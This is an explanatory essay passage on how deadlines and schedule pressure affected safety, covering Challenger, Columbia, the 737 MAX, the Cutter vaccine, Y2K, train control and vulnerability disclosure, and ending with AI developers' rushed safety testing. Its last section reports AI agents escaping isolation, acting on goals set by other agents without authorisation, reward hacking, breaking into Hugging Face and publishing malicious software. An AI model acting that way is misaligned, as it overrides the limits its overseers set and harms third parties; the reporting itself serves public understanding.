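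After the anomaly rule failed, a second check failed while *Columbia* was in orbit. Engineers who had seen film of the foam strike wanted military photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request, partly because nobody had shown that the photographs were necessary. As with *Challenger*, the engineers had to prove that there was a danger, but this time they needed the photographs to prove it. The manager who chaired the team overseeing the flight also worried that the foam problem would delay later flights. The Board thought NASA might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle if it had discovered the damage early enough.

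The Node 2 deadline probably had less influence on the *Columbia* accident than the flight rate had on *Challenger*. Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and managers had become used to it long before anyone chose a date for Node 2. Several of them denied that the schedule had affected their decisions. The best-supported claim is that the deadline made managers less willing to stop flights and investigate the foam in late 2002, when stopping would have saved the crew.

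### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The pressure began with competition from Airbus, which launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. The following July, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered a large number of Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new airliner, but instead it fitted larger engines to the 737, a 1960s design, and added MCAS because the engines changed how the aircraft handled.

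The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists many signs of haste. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012 they cut 2,000 hours from the electronics' regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken existing functions. Boeing later gave the chief project engineer stock options for keeping to schedule.

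But the decisions about MCAS had more to do with the cost of training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it. By 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing $391 million. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

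In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

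After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed, and the FAA could hardly insist on it without knowing what had changed. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

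The report, written by the Committee's Democratic staff, has uneven evidence on production pressure. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory, warned in June 2018 that rushed work was becoming dangerous, but the fatal design was already two years old. Boeing also wanted to avoid simulator training, but this was not quite deadline pressure, since avoiding the training would have saved the same money on a slower schedule. The race with Airbus best explains why Boeing adapted an old aircraft and why airlines could demand that the new version be cheap to adopt.

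Later findings support both parts of this explanation. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off a new 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. Workers had removed the panel for a repair and left out the four bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its factory staff properly, and some workers had told investigators about pressure to work too fast. This accident is much closer to the one Pierson feared. The FAA responded by limiting how many 737s Boeing could build each month, which for a time removed Boeing's incentive to speed up production.

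### The Cutter polio vaccine

On 12 April 1955, scientists announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a trial involving 1.8 million children. Parents were desperate for it before the summer, when polio spread most. A charity had already ordered millions of doses, and five American companies had stock ready to ship. Government advisers met for about two and a half hours that afternoon, and the health secretary licensed the vaccine the same day.

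Manufacturers made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. In some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California, part of the virus survived, probably because clumps of cell debris shielded it from the chemical. Paul Offit, a vaccine researcher who wrote a history of the accident, estimates that about 120,000 doses contained live virus and gave 40,000 children a mild form of polio. The vaccine permanently paralysed 51 of the children who received it and killed five. Vaccinated children also infected other people, of whom 113 were paralysed and five died.

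Independent testing of each batch was the safeguard that failed. For the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory had each tested every batch, and a company had to make a run of consecutive batches free of live virus. After the vaccine was licensed, the government relied mainly on the companies' own results. Cutter had found live virus in about a third of its batches and discarded them, but the rules did not require it to report this. The trial had used vaccine from two other companies, not Cutter. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen monkeys become paralysed after receiving samples of Cutter's vaccine, but her warning did not reach the advisers.

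Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April, and the government suspended the whole programme on 7 May. Officials then inspected every manufacturer and brought in stricter rules. Companies had to filter out clumps partway through the formaldehyde treatment, test larger samples with more sensitive methods, and again show that they could make safe batches consistently. Vaccination resumed within weeks, so the new rules caused little delay. Officials could have adopted most of them in early April, since the trial had already used some of them.

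### The rushed projects that nobody investigates

These four investigations began with a disaster, as did those of the 1967 Apollo fire and the Mars spacecraft lost in 1999. None of them can show how much schedule pressure raises the risk, because accident reports can at best establish how common such pressure is among disasters, not among all projects. Suppose investigators find schedule pressure in 90% of projects that end in disaster. If 90% of all projects are under similar pressure, it makes no difference to the risk. If 80% are, it multiplies the risk by 2.25, and if only 50% are, by nine.

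Some equally hurried projects went well. In 1984 NASA planned and carried out the rescue of two stranded satellites within ten months. The Rogers Commission mentions this success mainly as an example of how exciting projects took resources from routine work. Airbus was in the same race as Boeing, and its new A320 had no comparable crashes. All five vaccine companies received their licences on the same afternoon, but Cutter's vaccine caused nearly all the harm, with a smaller number of cases linked to Wyeth's.

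Witnesses also disagree about whether they were under pressure. Boisjoly believed that Thiokol's managers were under great pressure to launch. Hardy recalled the call as much like many other discussions before a flight, and the manager who had told Lund to change hats said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Each had a reason to remember it that way, Boisjoly because his warning had gone unheeded and the other two because they were accused of applying pressure.

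### Did anyone knowingly take the risk?

*Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the Rogers Commission's conclusion that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought the difference between the two was crucial. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

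In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers found unexpected damage, analysed it, and decided it was acceptable within some limit. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm the decision. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted and moved the limit a little further. They followed official procedures throughout, and even waivers were formally documented. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", which NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises as a process in which people gradually redefined anomalies as normal. Production pressure was part of the culture, so nobody had to give an improper order.

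On 27 January, the day before the accident, NASA called off *Challenger*'s launch because of strong crosswinds. This fits the account well, since it shows that managers were willing to lose a day when a written rule required it. They had no rule about the temperature of the joints, and after 24 earlier flights, they had come to think of the O-rings as a known problem.

The sociologist Charles Perrow replied that Vaughan had put too much weight on culture and too little on power. Thiokol's engineers did not regard a launch in freezing weather as normal, and they said so. Their managers overruled them to satisfy a customer. Vaughan answered that both sides still behaved as they had been trained to. Marshall asked for numbers, as it always did, and the engineers had few.

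Vaughan's theory explains the years from 1981 to 1985 better than it explains the final evening. It is also hard to test, because a manager who has stopped worrying and one who is hiding a worry may sign the same form. The *Columbia* accident report describes the same gradual acceptance, in this case of foam strikes, but it is not independent support for the theory because, according to NASA, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes this argument.

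If Vaughan is right, punishing reckless managers would not have prevented either accident, because the managers thought they were being careful. A limit that people set before seeing any damage, and that only an outsider could change, would have had a better chance. Perrow's view leads to a different remedy, giving engineers the power to stop a launch, though NASA could have adopted both.

### What the reports can establish

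Memos written before an accident are free of the hindsight that can distort later testimony. The Marshall engineers' objections of the late 1970s and the Boeing employees' plan of 2013 show what people knew and when. Investigators can also rule out causes, as the Rogers Commission did with the rumours about the State of the Union address. Above all, they can identify the check that would have prevented a particular accident and explain why nobody carried it out.

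Canada's polio vaccination programme helps show whether the check would work elsewhere. It began in the same spring as the American one, with the same kind of vaccine and as much public demand. But the Canadian government kept testing every batch in its own laboratory as well as relying on the manufacturer's tests. Canada had no outbreak like Cutter's, and it continued vaccinating while the American programme was suspended. It had a single main manufacturer, which made thorough testing easier, and that company may have been better at making vaccine. Even so, Canadian children got the vaccine about as soon as American children did, and their government did not give up the test that had protected the children in the trial.

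## Deadlines set for safety work itself

NASA, Boeing and Cutter were under pressure to deliver a launch, an airliner and a vaccine, respectively. Americans have also faced deadlines for safety work on car exhausts, old computer programs, railways and software flaws, with mixed results.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. The penalty was up to $10,000 for each car that failed. No existing technology could meet these standards, according to Equitable Growth (2016), so carmakers had to find one. Economists call this technology-forcing regulation.

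Customers would probably not have forced the change. Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, supported the law because individual buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car. Each buyer would pay the full extra cost but get only a tiny share of the benefit from cleaner air.

The car companies objected that the dates were impossible. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill could stop car production after 1 January 1975. The companies also doubted that any device could keep working for the required 50,000 miles.

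Outsiders had trouble judging these claims. Under a 1969 settlement with the government, carmakers could not share research on emissions controls. Vinsel says in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this created an "information vacuum". The law let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them, so the agency had to find out for itself what was possible. It held hearings between 1972 and 1975.

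In 1972 the EPA refused to suspend the deadline. A federal court made it reconsider, and in 1973 it granted the extra year but set interim limits that pushed most American carmakers towards a new device, the catalytic converter. Further delays moved the full hydrocarbon standard to 1980 and the carbon monoxide standard to 1981. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide standard, and new cars nationwide did not have to meet the original limit until the 1990s.

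Even so, most new American cars had converters in the 1975 model year. A coating of platinum or similar metals inside the converter turns carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so the oil companies had to change their product too. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the EPA's rules requiring unleaded petrol for these cars to 1974. A later version also treated nitrogen oxides.

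Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), which attributes much of the improvement to the catalytic converter. Drivers paid for the equipment, and many cars of the early 1970s ran badly because engineers had retuned their engines to pollute less. In a 1997 review, the EPA estimated that complying with the whole Clean Air Act from 1970 to 1990 cost about $0.5 trillion and produced benefits worth about $22 trillion. Those totals include factories and power stations, and the EPA was assessing its own programme. Even so, the costs would have to be many times higher to cancel the benefits.

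### Why the carmakers moved

Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, stress the regulator's credibility. A carmaker had little reason to spend heavily on research if it expected the EPA to give way. Competition also mattered, because a company that called the emissions standard impossible risked having a rival meet it, as Honda did in the early 1970s with an engine that needed no catalytic converter.

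*Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) used patents, technical papers and interviews to trace where inventions in car emissions control came from. It found that the strict standards forced innovation and shaped its direction. Component suppliers were important innovators in the 1970s, and carmakers gradually took the lead. The suppliers' role helps explain why the law worked, since those hoping to sell catalytic converters had a strong incentive to show that converters were possible.

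A rise in patents alone cannot show that the law caused it. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, compared patents with the rules made between 1970 and 1998 and found that both carmakers and suppliers had responded to the rules. In Western Europe, by comparison, most new cars lacked converters until European rules effectively required them in the early 1990s, although Ford and General Motors had the technology by 1975.

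The car companies therefore missed the original deadline, but the policy still worked. The extensions may even have helped, because the threat of closing down the car industry was never believable. Suspending the deadline for a year, with interim limits, kept the companies working on a problem they had not yet solved.

### The year 2000 problem

Nobody could suspend the deadline for fixing the millennium bug, or Y2K. Programmers had often stored years as two digits to save scarce computer memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900.

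Engineers could test for the Y2K fault by setting a clock forward. Thomas (2017), who had led such work for the consultancy Deloitte, gives several examples in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* When Chrysler tried the test at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers did not recognise the date and shut down the reactor.

The Y2K problem was hard to fix because of its scale. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms, and many firms had lost track of which version of their own software they were running. Programmers could rewrite every date with a four-digit year, which was thorough but expensive. A quicker fix, which only postponed the failure, was to have the program read, say, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as the 1900s.

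The rush to fix the Year 2000 bug produced automated tools so good at finding and fixing dates that the cost of repairs fell to a few cents per line of code. In 1996 experts had estimated $1 to $2 per line and expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. The deadline sped up engineering progress in this case, on a well-understood fault that millions of programs shared.

It also led to some careless work. Thomas reports that many companies replaced old systems instead of repairing them, ran late, and cut testing short. At midnight on 31 December 1999, a faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In Britain, an uncorrected error caused a hospital computer system to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women from January 2000, and more than 150 received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

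### Was the money wasted?

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put US spending on the problem at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates ran from $300 billion to $500 billion. The committee thought the spending was justified, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. But it reported that forecasters had expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, while tests in late 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%.

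Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K preparation was wasted and that organisations should mostly have waited and fixed whatever broke. Italy, which prepared late and little, had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses that did nothing. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so Quiggin thought the best forecast was that none would fail in 2000.

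The Italian example is weaker than it looks. Thomas quotes figures showing that Italy spent $97 per telephone line on the problem in 1999, about half the $195 that the United States spent. Italy also benefited from suppliers who had already corrected their products and from tools that others had paid to develop. Quiggin replies that Australia could have waited and benefited in the same way. Any one country could have done so, but it would not have worked if every country had waited.

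Stephen Horn, who chaired a House panel on the Y2K problem, took private companies' spending on it as proof that the work was needed, because their boards would not have allowed waste (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). Quiggin convincingly answers that managers had reason to overspend, since they would be blamed for any failure if they skipped the repairs but could credit the spending if nothing happened.

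No government seriously evaluated the Y2K work afterwards. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* quotes a guess by Leon Kappelman, who had worked on the preparations, that 80% to 90% of the money was well spent, but questions whether anyone can know if that is accurate. Critics and defenders of the work disagree less than their slogans suggest. Quiggin's *Y2K* accepts that a few critical systems needed special attention, and few people would now defend checking microwave ovens. The deadline got the necessary repairs done, but it gave managers no reason to limit the work to those repairs.

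### Train control

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. American accident investigators had recommended something like it since 1969. In September 2008, a commuter train driver who was texting passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles. The train hit a freight train, and 25 people died.

Within weeks, Congress ordered railroads to install the system by the end of 2015 on their main passenger routes and on busy freight lines that carried poisonous gases. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015), an earlier House bill would have let officials grant two-year extensions, and a Senate bill would have set a 2018 deadline. The final law set the 2015 deadline and did not let officials extend it.

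Most railroads missed it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 29 of them for GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), and 20 expected to finish one to five years late. They gave several reasons:

- The system had more than 20 major components. Nobody had designed or tested any of the existing ones to work together in this way, and many others were new.
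- Trains run on one another's tracks, so each railroad's equipment had to work with its neighbours'. One large freight railroad had to consider 260 other companies.
- Only two suppliers were developing the central servers, and smaller railroads struggled to get their attention.
- The regulator had about a dozen specialists. A railroad's safety plan could exceed 5,000 pages, and the first took about seven months to review.

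Some railroads tried to save time by installing equipment before the software was ready. One small railroad found thousands of defects in testing and had to fix them while installation continued. The railroads could work in parallel, but they all relied on the same few suppliers and reviewers. Commuter railroads were also short of money. The Federal Railroad Administration asked Congress for funds in every budget from 2011 to 2015 and got some in only one.

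The regulator could fine railroads up to $25,000 per violation per day. But Metro Magazine's *GAO rail operators years behind schedule implementing PTC* reported that the railroads warned they would probably shut down major routes unless Congress postponed the deadline. The chemical industry, which sends poisonous materials by rail, said a long shutdown would do "irreparable" harm (ASIS's *A Deadline Derailment* (2016)). In October 2015 Congress gave the railroads until the end of 2018, and up to two more years if they met certain conditions.

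GAO found that only four railroads had finished by the end of 2018 and that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) approved extensions for 36 others. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the FRA (2020) announced that positive train control was running on all 57,536 required route miles. By then, the government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

The second deadline probably worked better because a railroad could get extra time only by showing that it had installed its equipment, obtained its radio frequencies and begun using the system on part of its track. Officials could therefore see, years before the final date, which railroads were falling behind.

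People died because of the delay. In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a curve too fast in Philadelphia, on track where the system was not yet working, and eight people were killed. Three more died in a similar derailment in Washington State in December 2017. But the deadline did not make the project good value. Investigators had counted 300 preventable deaths in 46 years. At that rate the system would save about 130 lives in 20 years. Railroads expected to spend at least $12.5 billion on it, or almost $100 million per life, before counting the injuries and damage it would prevent. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) adds that the extra cost and the deadlines kept railroads from choosing a more capable system, which would have been safer and let them run more trains.

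### How a disclosure deadline works

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program can report it privately to the company that makes the program. The company may put off the repair, since its customers don't know about the flaw. To prevent this, many researchers set a disclosure deadline, when they will publish the details whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports in the United States, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

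The penalty for missing the deadline is publication, which doesn't require a regulator or court. Publication embarrasses the company and may help attackers, so the company wants to have a patch (a corrective update) ready first. But publishing an unfixed flaw also endangers users, who had no say in the delay. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The team soon added a 14-day grace period for companies that are about to release a fix.

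Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated how much publishing a software flaw speeds up its repair. Once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a company with a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw would patch 26% of such flaws within 30 days. At 2.5% a day, it would patch 53%. Published flaws may differ from secret ones in ways the researchers could not measure, so the true effect could be smaller.

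*A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), the team's own review, reports that companies had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws Project Zero sent them from 2019 to 2021 under a 90-day deadline they knew in advance. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one flaw missed its deadline that year, though 14% needed the grace period. These companies were mostly large and received unusually clear reports. Security teams were also getting better for other reasons, so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement.

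Project Zero has refined the rule with experience. Since 2021 it has withheld technical details for 30 days after an on-time patch, to give users time to install it. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the company has only seven days to fix it. In July 2025 the team began a trial of announcing, about a week after reporting each flaw, which product is affected and when the 90 days will end. It hopes to alert companies that build the faulty code into their own products, because their users aren't protected until those companies adopt the original author's fix.

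### Too many flaws to fix

By mid-November 2026, security databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%, so the number they exploit also roughly doubled.

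Repairs have not kept up with discoveries everywhere. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In a critical review, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the programs' maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The final share should be higher, because some reports were probably recent and some repairs may not have been recorded. By contrast, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026), but it has thousands of engineers, while a small program may have only a volunteer working in their spare time.

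AI speeds up finding software flaws more than fixing them, because searching can mostly be done in parallel. A company can run thousands of copies of a model on thousands of programs, and a copy that finds a flaw can often prove it by making the program crash. Fixing a flaw takes more steps, and many can't start until the previous one is done. A maintainer has to confirm the report, understand the cause, write a change that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it, and then users have to install it. AI can write the patch, but someone who knows the program still has to decide whether to trust it.

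A deadline cannot fix this shortage. Suppose a maintainer can repair 10 flaws a month but receives 20 reports. The backlog grows by 10 each month, so after three months a new report waits three months for repair, and reports that arrive later miss a 90-day deadline. Publishing the flaws at the deadline would expose users without making the maintainer any faster, and a maintainer who rushed might introduce new flaws.

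The PHP emergency showed that even a prompt patch carries risk. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and its developers released fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong, and many people feared that AI would let them do so before websites had updated. Word had also leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

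Five days later, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). The developers and website owners had moved fast enough, at least at first, but they had only two flaws to deal with, and everyone agreed both were urgent. They could not respond as quickly to every entry in a list of 100,000.

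### Target, penalty and ability to comply

A safety deadline needs a target that someone other than the person under pressure can measure. An inspector can measure a car's exhaust, an engineer can set a computer's clock forward to check for date errors, and a researcher can repeat an attack on a patched program. But a measurable target may be the wrong one if a company can meet it without removing the hazard. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to run their full pollution controls only when the software detected a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which inspectors who tested them only in a laboratory could not detect.

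The penalty for missing a deadline has to be one that someone would actually impose. A harsher penalty doesn't always work better. The threatened railroad shutdown frightened Congress more than it frightened the railroads. Project Zero's penalty is smaller, but companies expect the team to impose it because it has done so before. Interim deadlines also help, since a regulator can fine one late railroad far more easily than it can punish an entire industry on the final day.

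Finally, the people facing the deadline must be able to comply. The shipyards that repaired the Liberty ships in 1943 had the steel, the workers and a barrier they could see worked. Carmakers in 1970 had no finished device, but they had large research budgets and suppliers eager to sell them one. Small railroads had to wait for a supplier to respond, and many software maintainers have no budget at all. In those cases, officials or AI companies could do more good by paying for reviewers, or by sending a tested patch with each report, than by setting an earlier deadline.

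These conditions favour deadlines for applying a safety measure over deadlines for discovering one. A government could give AI developers a year to install a monitoring system that already works, and send auditors to check. If nobody yet knows how to build or test the system, a deadline may still attract money and talent, as the 1970 law did, but the regulator will need a plan for what to do if the deadline passes without a solution.

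## AI developers' safety work under fast release schedules

AI companies set launch dates for their models, and some have also set dates for their safety research. Most of what outsiders know about these dates comes from leaks to the press or documents that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish.

### Months of testing cut to days

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computers or cause other serious harm. In spring 2024, OpenAI had a new protocol for these tests and was about to launch GPT-4o. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush through the protocol to meet a May launch date, according to the Sun Journal's version of the story. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party.

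OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-4 Omni took one week. "We basically failed at the process," one source said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was allowing days for tests that had once taken months (Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025)). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called this "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

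OpenAI's reply is plausible for some tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built an automated system that attacks the company's own safeguards to find their weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic compared the system with outside hackers who had competed for rewards to get past its filters against biological weapons. Across eight questions and three versions of the filters, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times out of 24 and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the humans had taken weeks to months.

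But many copies of a model can do this kind of test in parallel, as they do when searching for software flaws. It is much harder to automate a search for bad behaviour that nobody has thought of. The press reports show that OpenAI's leaders had fixed a launch date before seeing the test results, so anyone who found a problem would have had to argue for cancelling the launch. The reports don't show that the shorter tests missed a danger.

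*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* says that outside testers also typically get only days before a release, while a European code of practice recommends at least 20 working days. The post is unreliable about Apollo, but it cites Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to debug the tests used to evaluate it when time was short. A deceptive model could have exploited that role to hide something.

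METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but found parts of the argument weak, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

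### OpenAI's four-year plan and Anthropic's goal for 2027

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but never provided that much, according to sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

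The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI did not carry out the plan, so the episode can't show whether four years was long enough. The public deadline did not secure the resources needed to meet it, whereas the wartime research office and Operation Warp Speed had both a deadline and the money.

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as well as what the model writes or does. He wanted it to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

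Anthropic now includes evidence from interpretability in the safety reports it publishes with new models. But after Claude models broke into real computer systems in 2026, interpretability provided only weak evidence about whether one of them had believed its own explanations. Anthropic's pre-release checks had also not shown that such serious misbehaviour was likely. The company has said that applying interpretability to a new model may take longer than the time available before its release.

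With weeks left before 2027, the tool is useful but seems well short of Amodei's goal. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, because nobody has a full list of a model's problems. Researchers can plant faults in a model and count how many they find with the tool, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic had earlier tried to use the pressure to launch models as a way to get safety work done. Its 2023 policy required some safeguards to be in place before the company launched or even trained a new model, so people who wanted to ship it had to finish them first. Anthropic hoped this would act as a "forcing function", and believes it did for its protections against biological and chemical weapons.

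In February 2026 the company revised the policy, separating what it would do regardless of its competitors from steps it would recommend to the whole industry but could not promise to take alone. It also began publishing dated goals that Anthropic describes as "ambitious, yet achievable". The log of changes kept by Anthropic (2026) and the older wordings in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) show what became of them:

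| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Choose ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Plan a highly isolated research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
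| Check that Claude's training and behaviour fit its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Automated red-teaming at least as good as outside hackers | 1 January 2027 | Met 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic has yet to meet several larger goals. By 1 January 2027, it wants to have AI investigating some cyberattacks with little human help and to keep complete records of its critical development work. A broad improvement in security is due in July.

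Anthropic has met most of its dates, but it was already "highly confident" of meeting some of the early ones. It moved the date for the isolated research environment because it needed the staff for more urgent security work, which seems a sensible reason. It also declined to set a new date for its work on customer data, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

The goal Anthropic retired concerned alignment. The company had kept its published principles up to date and tested models against them, but it had done less than planned to challenge its own safety arguments by testing its methods on deliberately misaligned models. It also stopped a routine review of training data, which was reasonable because the review had found nothing its other reviews had missed. Anthropic has not yet set another goal with a deadline for alignment, the area where its models failed in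 2026.

This pattern resembles the record of safety deadlines in other industries. Anthropic could show that it had written a report or built a prototype, but it is much harder to show that a model's behaviour will match a set of principles in untested situations.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had tried to keep the AI agents off the internet and, for the most part, apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week.

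In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company gives several causes:

- During training, the agents had sometimes received rewards for cheating, a problem called reward hacking.
- They rarely gave up on impossible-looking tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198.
- They took on goals from other agents without checking whether anyone had authorised them.
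- OpenAI had not used the safeguards from its public products in these tests. It later found that ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

People also missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

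In one exchange, an agent paused because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent went ahead, calling the message an authorisation, so the apparent permission may have mattered more than the deadline. PropensityBench's results have a similar ambiguity.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the partner. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Neither company had checked the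 internet connections carefully or monitored the tests in real time.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It had also found a fourth incident, from January.

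### Was haste a cause?

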